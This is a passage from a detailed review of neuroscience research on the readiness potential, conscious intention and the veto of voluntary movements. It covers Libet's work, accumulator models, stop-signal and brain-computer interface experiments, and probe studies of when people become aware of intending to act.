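Neurons fire in pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second, and a single equation can't show how they produce a signal that rises over two seconds. In 2024, Gavenas, Rutishauser, Schurger and Maoz simulated a network of such neurons, arranged in competing clusters. Slow-acting connections stabilised a cluster's activity once it had started to dominate. Although the network received no instruction to prepare a movement, some neurons began to fire gradually faster about two seconds before the network's activity crossed a threshold.

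The simulation also predicted that neurons that ramp up together would already tend to fire together before the ramp begins. The researchers found this pattern in single-neuron recordings from the human medial frontal cortex. This finding comes closer than a fit to averaged EEG to the evidence Bogler and colleagues had asked for. But it shows only that the ramps could come from spontaneous activity in clusters of neurons, and does not trace a particular fluctuation through to the movement it triggers.

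In Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions*, Gavenas mentions similar slow ramps before people think of creative ideas or freely recall events from their lives. If so, a ramp is not specific to preparing a movement. In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) obtained such ramps in a model of frontal and temporal brain areas, and they still describe the debate between early and late decisions as open. More simulations like this are unlikely to end the debate, because both accounts can explain a ramp. The accounts differ over whether people have already begun preparing to move while the signal rises, which is why the 2025 experiment *Probing for intentions* interrupted people to ask them.

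### Choices with consequences

The accumulator model relies on noise to time the movement because Libet's task gives people no reason to prefer one moment to another. Philosophers call this kind of arbitrary selection picking, as when a shopper takes one of several identical tins, and distinguish it from choosing for a reason. If the readiness potential comes from the noise that decides arbitrary selections, it should disappear when people choose for reasons.

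Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 people, who first rated 50 charitable causes. In each trial they saw two of the causes and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In some blocks, the key determined which cause would receive a $1,000 donation. In the others, each cause received $500 whichever key they pressed. People saw the same display and made the same movements in both kinds of block.

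| | Choice with consequences | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 s | 0.99 s |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| People with a reliable downward drift in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Lateralized readiness potential | Present | Present, with no reliable difference |

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but none distinguishable from zero before choices with consequences. The strength of the evidence for a complete absence depends on the baseline voltage. With a baseline from before the causes appeared, the data could not distinguish a small potential from none. With a baseline from between 1 and 0.5 seconds before the key press, the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential in the final half second as if there was one. It is therefore safer to describe the potential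 before choices with consequences as absent or much reduced.

People took more than twice as long over the choices with consequences, which might have blurred the signal. To check, Maoz and colleagues compared each person's faster consequential choices, which averaged 1.63 seconds, with their slower arbitrary ones, which averaged 1.40 seconds. The difference in the readiness potential remained, including when they allowed for eye movements and changed how they filtered the EEG.

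People took longer to choose between causes they had rated similarly (2.52 seconds, against 2.13 for causes they had rated differently), and their choices were less consistent. This suggests that they were still deciding when they saw the names, rather than treating the name of their favourite cause as a cue to press a key. They could also hardly have memorised a response for each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

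The lateralized readiness potential, which is closer to the movement, was about the same in both conditions, so people evidently prepared to move a hand in both. If the earlier build-up were a general sign of preparing a voluntary movement, it should also have appeared in both conditions. This result counts against the first premise of Libet's argument more directly than the accumulator model does.

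Maoz and colleagues extended that model to explain the difference. One pair of accumulators, in an unspecified "Region X", compares the value of the two causes, and another pair, in the supplementary motor area beneath the electrode, accumulates mostly noise. Whichever pair is relevant to the decision triggers the key press. When the first pair triggers it, the noise in the second can be at any level, so the simulated signal before the press has only a slight slope. This matches the EEG, but the researchers obtained the match by removing the second pair's threshold in those trials. The simulation shows that the accumulator account can accommodate the result, but it is not separate evidence for two mechanisms.

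A consequential act can still have a readiness potential. *To jump or not to jump* (2018) reports a typical readiness potential in EEG recordings from two people before 192-metre bungee jumps. The sample is small, but the result is compatible with that of Maoz and colleagues if the potential depends on how people decide when to move. Someone on the platform may have good reasons to jump but none to go at this second rather than the next. The people choosing between charities had to press as soon as they had decided, so their reasons also determined when they moved.

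Libet's result therefore can't simply be extended from bending a wrist to the decisions for which people hold one another responsible. A driver who slows down because a child is near the kerb has a reason to do it at that moment, and a readiness potential recorded in Libet's task is not evidence either that her brain decided before she knew or that she decided consciously. Some brain activity must precede such a decision, even if it isn't a readiness potential, and Maoz and colleagues did not ask their participants when they became aware of their choice.

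## Whether a started action can still be stopped, from 2007

If the early readiness potential is not yet a decision, people should still be able to stop after it has begun. Libet's veto requires this, and the noise account also predicts it. A veto is also the earliest correction consciousness could make. For example, a driver about to brake for a plastic bag might keep her foot still. This is a conscious correction only if she can cancel a movement her brain has begun to prepare and her awareness helps cancel it.

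### Cancelling at the last moment

An intention that someone forms and then cancels is hard to study. As *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* points out, no outside signal prompts it and no movement follows it. Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, therefore relied on people's reports. Fifteen people lay in an fMRI scanner, watched a clock and had three seconds in each trial to press a button at a moment of their choice. In some trials of their own choosing, they stopped just before pressing. They reported when they had intended to press or decided to hold back.

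The dorsal fronto-median cortex, on the midline of the brain above the eyes, was more active when people cancelled the press than when they pressed. The supplementary motor area was active in both cases, which the researchers took as a sign that people had planned the press even when they cancelled it. Farah, in *Saying no to yourself*, adds that when the fronto-median area was more active in a trial, the motor region that carries out the action was less active. This is consistent with the fronto-median area inhibiting the motor region, though a correlation does not show which affects which.

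The participants knew they would have to cancel some presses, so they may have rehearsed a press they never meant to make. The same doubt applies to Libet's experiment in which people cancelled a movement at a pre-set time.

According to Society for Neuroscience's *Area Responsible for 'Self-Control' Found in the Human Brain* (2007), people who cancelled most often also showed the largest difference in activity, which might help explain why some people are impulsive. But the participants chose how often to cancel, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well they could stop when they needed to.

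Later experiments used other tasks, such as the marble task in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* (Schel, Kühn and colleagues, 2014), where people choose whether to make a response they are strongly inclined to make. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* reports that such tasks point to parietal and lateral prefrontal areas and to an area just in front of the supplementary motor area. Researchers therefore disagree about where in the brain an intentional veto originates. fMRI is also too slow to show whether the veto fits between the conscious intention and the last moment for stopping.

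### A contest against a computer

Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes an experiment that solves the timing problem by telling people when to stop. A computer monitored each person's EEG and turned on a red light when it detected a readiness potential. If the potential starts a process that people cannot stop, they should move despite the light.

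Twelve people took part, but the computer could not reliably detect the readiness potentials of two of them, which left ten. Each sat with the right foot just in front of a pedal on the floor. When a circle on the screen turned green, they had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red. They earned a bonus for presses that the red light did not interrupt, and for waiting longer before pressing. The contest had three stages:

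1. The red light came on at random moments. Afterwards, the researchers trained the computer to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before each movement from the 1.2 seconds before each trial began.
2. The computer analysed the latest 1.2 seconds of EEG every hundredth of a second, and turned on the red light when the pattern looked enough like a readiness potential. The participants did not know that anything had changed.
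3. The researchers told the participants that the computer was trying to predict them, and asked them to be unpredictable.

In 40 per cent of the trials in the last two stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. The other trials ended as follows:

| Outcome | Random light | Computer, people not told | Computer, people told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
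| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Muscle became active after the red light, but no press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| No sign of movement after the red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

When the light came on at random, people began to move in only about a tenth of red-light trials, (1.2 + 2.2) ÷ 33.5. When the computer chose the moment, they began to move in about half, so it was often turning the light on shortly before a movement. After people were told about the computer, they moved undetected about as often as before, and their average readiness potential kept its shape. Schultze-Kraft allows that people might learn to change it with more practice.

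People hardly ever moved if the red light came more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles would have become active. In trials where the light stayed green, many of the computer's predictions came that early and were followed by a movement. So people could apparently still stop after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came early enough.

But in the trials with no sign of movement, there may have been nothing to cancel. The computer could have mistaken a random fluctuation for a readiness potential while the person was just waiting. The researchers therefore looked for another sign of preparation, a weakening of certain EEG rhythms, which also precedes movement but has a different source in the brain. Software trained to detect this sign was 58.9 per cent accurate in the trials without movement, compared with 50.5 per cent when the light had come on at random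 and about 65 per cent when people did move. Some of the trials without movement were therefore probably real cancellations, but the recordings can't show which ones.

This is strong evidence against the view that movement inevitably follows once the readiness potential begins. But as Schultze-Kraft acknowledges, it doesn't show when the decision occurs. People may have reversed a decision made a second before the movement, or the red light may have stopped them before they had decided.

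### Why the limit is about 200 milliseconds

A command from the motor cortex takes only 25 to 30 milliseconds to reach the calf, so the journey to the muscle explains little of the 200 milliseconds. Schultze-Kraft attributes the limit to the time people need to react to a stop signal, which earlier experiments had also put at about 200 milliseconds. In the standard model of such experiments, a process that leads to the movement races against one that stops it. In the contest, people pressed the pedal an average of 316 milliseconds after muscle onset. If stopping takes 200 milliseconds, the race has three possible results:

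| Red light, relative to muscle onset | Stopping takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ms before | 50 ms before | No movement |
| 150 ms before | 50 ms after | The foot starts to move but does not press the pedal |
| 150 ms after | 350 ms after | The foot has already pressed the pedal |

The last moment to prevent the press would then be about 316 − 200 = 116 milliseconds after muscle onset. The recordings fit this estimate. When people pressed despite the red light, the light had usually come on after the muscle was active. When they started to press but stopped, it had generally come on earlier.

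Deecke and the neuroscientist Surjo Soekadar replied to the study that people can alter a movement even after muscle activity has begun. The contest's results support them. When people moved despite a red light, they broke off the movement before pressing the pedal more than 40 per cent of the time. The 200-millisecond limit therefore applies to preventing any movement at all, and people can still correct the movement for some time afterwards. Muscle activity also does not have to produce a visible movement. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes earlier stop-signal experiments in which the muscle became active in some trials where people successfully stopped.

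Schultze-Kraft also concluded that the brain has a final stage in which it can no longer prevent a movement from starting. The contest does not require this stage to last 200 milliseconds, because the delay in responding to the light is enough to explain the result. In the table's second row, for example, the brain might still have been able to cancel the movement 40 milliseconds before muscle onset, but the light had not yet taken effect. *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* describes a computer model that suggests how a real final stage could arise. In the model, repeated practice creates motor circuits whose activity reinforces itself, so a movement becomes hard to stop once its circuit is fully active.

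The limit also depends on the signal. *Probing for intentions* cites an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett in which people could no longer hold back if the signal came less than about 130 milliseconds before the movement. The signal was a tone, and people generally react faster to sounds than to lights. The participants also moved a finger, and commands from the brain reach the hand about 10 milliseconds sooner than they reach the calf.

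The 200-millisecond limit is only approximate. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* predicts that the point of no return varies from trial to trial, and warns that it may be impossible to tell when a person has passed it on a given trial. It therefore advises against letting a computer trigger critical actions as soon as it detects preparation. A car that braked on detecting a driver's readiness potential would brake sooner, but it would also brake when the driver began preparing to brake for a plastic bag and then decided not to.

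### The time left for a conscious veto

For Libet's veto, the person has to become aware of the urge before it is too late to stop the movement. The time available is

interval from the wish to muscle onset − final stretch that the brain cannot recall.

With Libet's figure of 50 milliseconds for the final stretch, the result depends on W:

| Estimate of W | Wish before muscle onset | Time left |
|---|---|---|
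| Libet's rounded average | 200 ms | 150 ms |
| Libet's average, corrected with the skin pulses | 150 ms | 100 ms |
| Average of 33 studies in Braun and colleagues' analysis | 122 ms | 72 ms |
| Shum and colleagues, right hand in warm water | 17 ms | None |

If the brain can stop a hand movement until the command leaves the motor cortex, the final period when stopping is impossible lasts only about 15 milliseconds. That would add 35 milliseconds to each of the first three results and leave 2 milliseconds in the last. The uncertainty about W matters more than this change, because people can misread the clock by more than the whole time available.

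In that time the person has to reject the urge and stop the movement. In the contest, seeing the light and stopping took about 200 milliseconds. That figure includes the final stretch, so it should be compared with the whole interval from awareness of the urge to muscle onset. If a conscious veto took as long, a person who became aware of the urge 200 milliseconds before muscle onset would barely stop in time, and one who became aware of it 150 milliseconds before would be 50 milliseconds too late.

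But the limit for an outside signal can't be applied directly to a change of mind, because seeing the light and recognising that it is red takes up part of the 200 milliseconds. If that part is 80 milliseconds, stopping takes the other 120, and someone who became aware of the urge 150 milliseconds before muscle onset would have 30 milliseconds to reject it.

A change of mind could also take longer than a response to a light. The participants in the contest had agreed to stop whenever the light turned red, so they did not have to decide whether to stop. A driver who sees something blow across the road has to judge whether it is worth braking for. But she may have begun to doubt that it is a child before she felt any urge to brake, which would give the veto more time. The experimenters knew to the millisecond when the red light came on, but nobody can record when a doubt begins.

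Schultze-Kraft notes that the limit of 200 milliseconds matches Libet's uncorrected W, and suggests that if people become aware of their intention when the brain commits to the movement, that moment would act like an internal starting signal. A veto begun then would have little chance of stopping the movement in time. But the match may be a coincidence. The limit was 130 milliseconds when the signal was a tone, and there is no reason why using a tone should change when people become aware of their intentions.

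### Whether a veto has unconscious causes

Even if there is enough time for a veto, the brain may begin the veto unconsciously, as it seems to begin the urge. The regress objection to Libet's proposal is that a second conscious decision could approve or reject the veto, but it would also need a cause, and so on without end.

Libet defended his claim that the veto might need no unconscious preparation. He argued that awareness of the decision to veto may require earlier brain activity, but the decision itself need not. He cited his experiments on touch, in which the same information could be present in the brain with or without awareness. But in those experiments, the information was available first, and awareness required longer stimulation. If a veto works the same way, the brain decides to veto before the person is aware of the decision, which is the conclusion Libet wanted to avoid.

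In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) analysed the EEG of 13 people for brain activity that precedes a decision to hold back. After a warning, people saw a coloured circle that signalled one of four instructions: press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, do not press it, or choose between pressing at once and delaying. They studied delays because a delayed press, unlike a cancelled one, can be measured.

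A slow negative wave built up between the warning and the circle. When people had a choice, the wave was stronger before they pressed quickly than before they delayed. This difference appeared 150 to 50 milliseconds before the circle, when people did not yet know that they would have a choice. It did not appear when the circle told them what to do. People also took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond when they had a choice, which suggests that they decided after seeing the circle.

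The researchers counted the slower half of each person's free responses as delays without asking what people had chosen, so a quick decision followed by a slow press would be misclassified. They argued that the gap of about 600 milliseconds between the halves was too large to come from lapses of attention. But response times fell less clearly into two groups when people chose than when they followed instructions, so it is less certain that the halves reflect different decisions.

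The title of the study therefore claims more than the data can support. Earlier brain activity seems to have made one choice more likely, but that doesn't mean it settled the choice. Libet could accept the result, because he allowed unconscious processes to influence a veto without determining it. But the experiment makes his special treatment of the veto harder to defend, since decisions to hold back seem to depend on earlier brain activity much as decisions to act do.

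Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, argues that the objection comes from Libet's picture of the person, in which the brain produces urges and movements by itself and the person is like a driver whose only control is the brake. A veto that starts in the brain then seems to happen to her. Reimer finds a similar picture in Schultze-Kraft's comparison with dominoes, where the person stands outside the row and removes one. If people are not separate from their brains, the processes that start and stop a movement are part of how a person acts. A veto that begins unconsciously is then still the person's own, as Velmans had also argued.

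This reply concerns whose decision the veto is. Neither it nor the regress objection shows whether awareness helps to stop the movement. A conscious correction can have unconscious causes. An unconscious process could produce awareness of an urge, and that awareness could then help to cancel the movement. The regress is a serious problem for Libet because he wanted a decision that no unconscious process had determined, but a conscious error-correcting layer does not need one.

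### Stopping at a signal that nobody sees

In *Free will beyond confusion*, Schleim (2026) takes the contest as evidence of conscious control, because people stopped in response to a light they consciously saw. He argues that unconscious brain activity would threaten responsibility only if it forced people to act in ways they could not consciously object to. The contest counts against the idea that the early readiness potential forces a movement. But every red light was visible, so the experiment can't show whether people needed to be aware of the light to stop.

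Simon van Gaal and colleagues made this comparison in *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009). People responded quickly to one stimulus, but had to hold back if a stop signal followed. In some trials, another image masked the stop signal so that people did not notice it. According to *Consciousness and cognitive control*, they still sometimes stopped completely, and otherwise responded more slowly than usual. In a related experiment, people who were better at stopping after masked signals also had a larger brain wave after those signals. This wave may mark the start of inhibition.

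These results show that the brain can begin to inhibit a response even when the person is unaware of the signal to stop. But unseen signals were much less effective than visible ones. In *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior* (2011), people often stopped after a visible signal but rarely after a masked one, which mainly slowed them down.

Masking a stop signal may impair stopping because people are no longer aware of the signal. But a mask also interrupts the brain's processing of the signal, so the stop process may be too weak or too late to prevent the action, whether or not awareness contributes anything. To separate these explanations, researchers would need signals that produce equally strong brain responses but that people see in some trials and miss in others.

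The participants had also consciously learned what the stop signal meant, so an unseen signal could trigger a rule they had knowingly adopted, much as agreeing to flex a wrist prepared Libet's students to act. They were unaware only of the signal and still knew that they were trying to respond. Libet's veto starts from awareness of one's own urge, and hiding a stop signal does not remove that awareness.

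## Interrupting people to ask what they intend, 2008 to 2026

A conscious veto requires awareness of the urge before the movement, but most estimates of when that awareness begins come from people who have already moved. Moving may change their answers, as the late beeps and delayed videos did in Banks and Isham's experiments. *Are we aware of what we are about to do?* distinguishes two kinds of theory. In prospective theories, a conscious intention is a readout of the brain's preparation for an act. In retrospective theories, people infer the intention afterwards to make sense of what they did. To test these theories, researchers have interrupted people before they move and asked whether they were about to move.

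### Tones that make movements disappear

Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced this method in 2008 as an alternative to Libet's clock that did not require people to remember when anything had happened. People moved a finger whenever they liked while tones sounded at unpredictable moments. If a tone came when they were already preparing to move, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise, they had to ignore the tone.

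Cancelled movements leave a gap in the tones counted before movements, and the start of that gap shows when the intention begins. Suppose that 40 tones would fall in each half-second before a movement if people ignored every tone. If people can tell that they are preparing to move from 1.4 seconds beforehand, they will cancel the movement whenever a tone comes after that point, and the tone will not be counted because no movement follows it. There will still be 40 tones per half-second earlier than 1.4 seconds before a movement, but almost none from then until the last 130 milliseconds, when about 10 tones will appear because it is too late to stop. To find where the gap begins, *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* compares the timing of tones followed by a movement with the timing of all the scheduled tones.

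In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) give Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate as 1,420 milliseconds before the movement, about seven times as early as the wish in Libet's experiment. Hallett later wrote that how early people can become aware of a coming movement may depend on how researchers ask about it.

*Probing for intentions*, a 2025 paper by Jake Gavenas, Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz, points out that the estimate assumes people can judge instantly whether they are preparing to move. Suppose the judgement takes 300 milliseconds and the intention begins 1,100 milliseconds before the movement. If a tone comes 1,400 milliseconds before a person would have moved, her intention will have formed by the time she finishes judging, and she will cancel. The gap then starts 300 milliseconds too early.

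The method also assumes that judging their intentions does not disturb people's preparation to move. If every tone made people pause for a second to consider their answer, they would hardly ever move in the second after a tone. That would produce a one-second gap even if nobody had intended anything before the tone.

### An intention that people report only when asked

Matsuhashi and Hallett explained the difference between their result and Libet's with a model that has two thresholds. Even when asked, people cannot report an intention until preparation for the movement has grown past a "latent" threshold. After that, they can report it if something draws their attention to it. When preparation crosses a higher, "spontaneous" threshold, they notice the intention without being asked. On this account, probes detect the lower crossing and Libet's clock measures the higher one, so both estimates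 could be right.

Suppose a passenger asks a driver whether she is taking the next exit. She says yes, and realises that she was about to signal. She may have been dimly aware of this before the question, or the information may have been available in her brain without being conscious until the passenger asked. Her answer would be the same either way. Matsuhashi and Hallett's method has the same limitation, because people's responses to a tone show what they can find out about themselves when prompted, not what they would have experienced without the tone.

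The model resembles Schurger's 2018 version of the accumulator, in which a signal crosses a warning threshold shortly before it triggers a movement. But Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz argue that the accumulator gives no reason to expect any particular event one or two seconds before a movement. In the basic version, the only events are the start of the trial and the final threshold crossing.

### Evidence that the readiness potential tracks reported intention

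In *Latent awareness*, Parés-Pujolràs, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested whether people gain access to an intention as preparation builds up. If they do, the readiness potential should be stronger before interruptions that catch them preparing to move. The researchers interrupted people at random moments during a self-paced task and had them press the key immediately if they had already begun preparing. A drift like the readiness potential preceded the interruptions when people pressed the key to report preparation, but not when they reported none.

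In *Preparation and execution of voluntary action both contribute to awareness of intention* (2020), Schultze-Kraft, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had a computer present a cue either when it detected a readiness potential or when it detected none. The cue told the person to move or to stay still, and afterwards she said whether she had felt about to move when the cue appeared.

People reported an intention more often when the computer had detected a readiness potential. They also did so more often when they had just moved, even though the cue had told them to move. Reports were most likely when the computer had detected a readiness potential and the person moved soon after the cue. This supports both kinds of theory, since the reports depended on the brain's state before the cue and on what people did after it.

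The effect of moving does not necessarily mean that people invented an intention. In Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene's experiment with clicks, people responded faster when the EEG was already more negative. Someone who responds to a cue unusually quickly could reasonably infer from her speed that she had been ready to move, and a report based on that inference could still be correct.

Both experiments left it unclear which part of the readiness potential matters. In the 2019 experiment, people reported preparation by pressing the same key they used for their ordinary movements. Some presses counted as reports might therefore have been movements that people could no longer stop when the probe came. A strong readiness potential would precede these presses whether or not people were aware of preparing them.

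The computer in the 2020 experiment probably also detected mainly the later part of the readiness potential. Gavenas and colleagues cite a study that predicted movements from EEG with 78 per cent accuracy, but on average only 620 milliseconds in advance, although the readiness potential begins more than 1.5 seconds before a movement. In 2023, the group behind the 2019 study had people make ordinary movements with one hand and report preparation with the other, so that the two could no longer be confused. The negative drift was now stronger before probes that people followed with an ordinary movement than before probes at which they reported preparing. In a second experiment, people rated how ready to move they had felt, and the size of the drift did not predict their ratings. The researchers concluded that their earlier result was probably due in part to ordinary movements that people were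 preparing without being aware of it.

### Setting aside the movements people could not stop

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz recruited 24 students. In each trial, the students waited about three seconds without counting, then pressed the space bar with their right hand whenever they felt like it. If they heard a tone before pressing, they had to hold back completely, whether or not they had been preparing to move. A second after the tone, the screen showed the question "Were you preparing to move when the tone occurred?" They answered yes, no or unsure with their left hand.

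When a press came within 200 milliseconds of the tone, the researchers assumed that the student could no longer have stopped it. They treated later presses as lapses of attention and excluded them. They also left out four students who showed no visible readiness potential before ordinary movements, so the EEG results come from 20 people. The trials with a tone divided as follows:

| After the tone | Share of trials with a tone | EEG before the tone |
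|---|---|---|
| Pressed within 200 ms | 24.1% | Strong negative drift |
| Stopped, and reported preparing | 26.9% | Slight negative drift |
| Stopped, and reported not preparing | 40.4% | Slight negative drift |
| Stopped, and was unsure | 8.7% | Not analysed |

Gavenas and colleagues compared the voltage in the quarter-second before the tone. The Bayes factor for a difference between "preparing" and "not preparing" answers was 0.091, or about 11 to 1 in favour of no difference. The voltage fell by about 0.5 millionths of a volt per second before "preparing" answers and by 0.7 before "not preparing" answers, but this difference was not reliable either. The students apparently did not answer at random, because they were seldom unsure and said yes more often the longer they had waited.

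When the researchers added the presses that people could not stop to the "preparing" trials, a drift like the one in the 2019 study appeared. On average, each student contributed about 20 "preparing" trials and 16 presses that she could not stop. Suppose the voltage before the tone is −1 in the first group and −5 in the second, in invented units. The combined average is

(20 × −1 + 16 × −5) ÷ 36 = −2.8,

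nearly three times the value for the "preparing" trials alone. This doesn't prove that the earlier study went wrong in this way, but it shows that a fairly small number of such movements could have produced its result.

But removing these trials also removes the moments when people were closest to moving and perhaps most likely to be aware of an intention. The result therefore applies to the early part of the readiness potential, and the last part may still contribute to awareness. The three groups of trials were also less distinct than the table suggests. The voltage before "preparing" answers did not differ clearly from the voltage before presses that people could not stop (Bayes factor 1.6), although the drift was steeper before those presses.

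### A report that depends on what follows the tone

If people knew whether they were preparing, but the readiness potential was the same in both cases, they must have based their answers on something else. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz used simulations to look for what that might be. They first modelled the traditional view, in which an unconscious decision starts the build-up and people report preparing if the tone comes after that decision. This model predicted a difference between the two cases before the tone, which the EEG did not show.

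They then tried the noisy accumulator and the linear model, in which the signal climbs steadily towards the threshold, and combined each with two ways of answering the question. In the first, people report that they were preparing if the signal is high when the tone comes. Both models then predict a difference before the tone, because a signal that is high at the tone was probably high just before it. In the second, people answer according to whether the signal rises or falls during the 200 milliseconds after the tone.

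Only the noisy accumulator with the answer based on later activity gave nearly identical curves before the tone. With the values from 2012, a signal at 0.15 would on average rise by 0.007 in the next 200 milliseconds, and a signal at 0.25 would fall by 0.003. The starting level therefore makes a difference of only 0.01. Noise typically changes the signal by

0.1 × √0.2 = 0.045

over the same period, more than four times as much. The direction after the tone consequently reveals little about the level before it. In the linear model, the signal keeps rising at the same rate, so its slope after the tone is also its slope before the tone.

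In this model, people's answers about whether they were preparing to move when the tone sounded draw on brain activity that came after it. Someone who says she was preparing may be reporting that her preparation kept rising for a fifth of a second after the tone. Researchers introduced probes to avoid reports shaped by later events, but a smaller version of that problem would remain even though nobody had moved. Similar models explain people's confidence in a decision by how the evidence changes after they decide.

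The simulations do not show that people answer this way. The model predicts that the EEG will drift in different directions after the tone depending on the answer, but Gavenas and colleagues saw no such difference, perhaps because the brain's response to the tone hid it. They also tried Schurger's 2018 version, in which the readiness potential reflects the noise going into the accumulator. This version predicted a difference before the tone with both ways of answering. The 2025 data also did not reproduce the stronger readiness potential after short waits that had supported the 2018 version.

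Gavenas and colleagues think it more likely that the reports rely at least partly on another signal. When the simulated answers did not depend on the accumulator, all the models showed equal curves before the tone, so in that case the result would no longer favour any of them. One candidate is beta power, the strength of EEG rhythms at roughly 12 to 30 cycles per second, which falls over the motor cortex as people get ready to move. Beta power in the lower part of this range was reduced before "preparing" answers, and the 2023 study had also linked beta power to reported preparation. But the 2025 evidence was weak. The difference was statistically significant in one analysis, while the Bayes factor of 0.71 slightly favoured no difference. Even a reliable difference could mean that people could access their preparation when asked but had not been aware of it beforehand.

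### Asking typists about the next word

People who press a key at an arbitrary moment may have little intention to notice. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard therefore had 51 touch-typists, 23 in one experiment and 28 in another, type words of their own choice. For each of 24 categories, such as animals, they had a minute to type as many words as they could. Sometimes a beep sounded between two words, and the screen showed the question "Were you about to type your next word?" Those who said yes then typed the word they had in mind.

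Because the beep interrupted the next word, Huang and colleagues had to estimate when it would have begun, using the person's other pauses and how far into the minute she was. They calculated that the chance of a yes reached 50 per cent 1,081 milliseconds before the estimated start of the word in the first experiment and 1,295 milliseconds before it in the second. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first estimate ran from 395 to 1,766 milliseconds. After they used simulations to correct for bias in the method, the average estimates were 1,881 and 1,791 milliseconds.

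These times fit Matsuhashi and Hallett's estimate better than Libet's, but they are hard to compare with either. The average pause between words in the second experiment was only 2.2 seconds, so a corrected time of 1.8 seconds covers most of a typical pause. Someone who thinks of "frog" and "toad" together already has "toad" in mind when she finishes saying "frog", so the result may partly measure how far ahead people think of words.

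Huang and colleagues also recorded EEG in the second experiment and got usable data from 26 people. In the last second before the beep, a negative drift like the readiness potential was stronger when people went on to say yes. They also looked for an early sign of which hand would start the word. Touch-typists use the left hand for some letters and the right for others, so the word a person named indicated which hand she would have used first. The EEG already differed between the two sides of the brain before the beep.

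The evidence for this difference between the sides was modest. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (P = 0.03), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not in a check on 20 people with a different electrical reference (P = 0.08). The researchers could calculate it only when people named a word, so they could not compare it with trials in which people said no. If the finding is correct, the brain had begun to prepare a particular hand before the beep at which people reported their intention. So an intention that people can report more than a second before acting may still come after some preparation.

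### Why the two experiments disagree

The 2025 and 2026 experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether the readiness potential is related to reported intention, but they differed in several ways.

| | Gavenas and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Press a key at an arbitrary moment | Find a word in a category and type it |
| Question | Whether the person was preparing to move | Whether she was about to type a word, and which |
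| Movements people could not stop | Presses within 200 ms of the tone, analysed separately | Answers other than yes or no, often words from the task, excluded |
| Average number of yes answers per person | 20 | 45 |
| Readiness potential before a yes | No different from before a no | Stronger than before a no |

The question about typing is easier to answer, because a person only needs to have the word "giraffe" in mind to know that she was about to type it. The drift before a yes could therefore come from finding a word and have little or nothing to do with preparing to move the fingers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate searching for a word from preparing to type it.

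Two features of the signal suggest it was not an ordinary readiness potential. It was strongest further forward on the head than usual, and it was larger than the signal before words that no beep had interrupted, even though averaging over different moments of the same build-up should have made it smaller. Huang and colleagues suggest that beeps were more likely to fall in long pauses, when people were switching from one group of words to another, such as from amphibians to big cats. Such switches may take more mental effort. Maoz and colleagues' experiment with charities is another reason for caution. They found little or no readiness potential when people acted as soon as they had made a meaningful choice, and a typist who types each word as soon as she finds it is in a similar position.

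The treatment of movements that people could not stop may also have contributed. In the typing experiment with EEG, Huang and colleagues excluded 2.4 per cent of the answers because they were neither yes nor no. They estimated from the timing of the keystrokes that people could no longer hold back a word in the last 600 to 800 milliseconds before it. If beeps had been spread evenly over an average pause, the share falling in the last 700 milliseconds would have been

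0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 32 per cent.

The real share was probably lower, because the beeps came on average only 620 milliseconds after the previous word. Even so, the contrast with 2.4 per cent suggests that the estimated limit is too long or that the exclusion missed some late beeps. If late beeps remained among the yes answers, the last part of the readiness potential could have produced some of the difference.

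The early beeps also affected the EEG analysis, which covered the second before each beep and so often included the end of the previous word. Huang and colleagues ran further analyses and concluded that this could not explain the difference between yes and no.

The two groups also used different reference points for the voltage. Gavenas and colleagues set it to zero between 2.5 and 2 seconds before the tone, while Huang and colleagues used the last 10 milliseconds before the beep. With this late reference, the curves always end near zero and a negative drift appears as a higher voltage earlier on, so the result depends mainly on how far the signal falls before the beep. But Gavenas and colleagues also compared slopes, which don't depend on the reference point, and found no difference. The choice of reference point alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement.

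The most plausible explanation is that the experiments measured different intentions. People in one experiment judged whether they were preparing a movement whose timing did not matter, while people in the typing study judged whether they had found something to type. The typing study is good evidence that people can know what they are about to do before doing it, but weaker evidence that the readiness potential provides this knowledge. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could ask people to find a word and then wait for an urge to type it, and interrupt them during the search and during the wait.

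### The readiness potential as a source of information

*Tuning into the brain* (2025) proposes that the readiness potential may contribute to people's reports of an intention and sometimes trigger them, but that it is neither the decision nor the cause of the intention. The proposal rests on a new analysis of five earlier experiments by the same researchers. They argue that the signal belongs to the last stages of brain processing before a movement, which makes it useful to someone trying to judge whether she is about to move.

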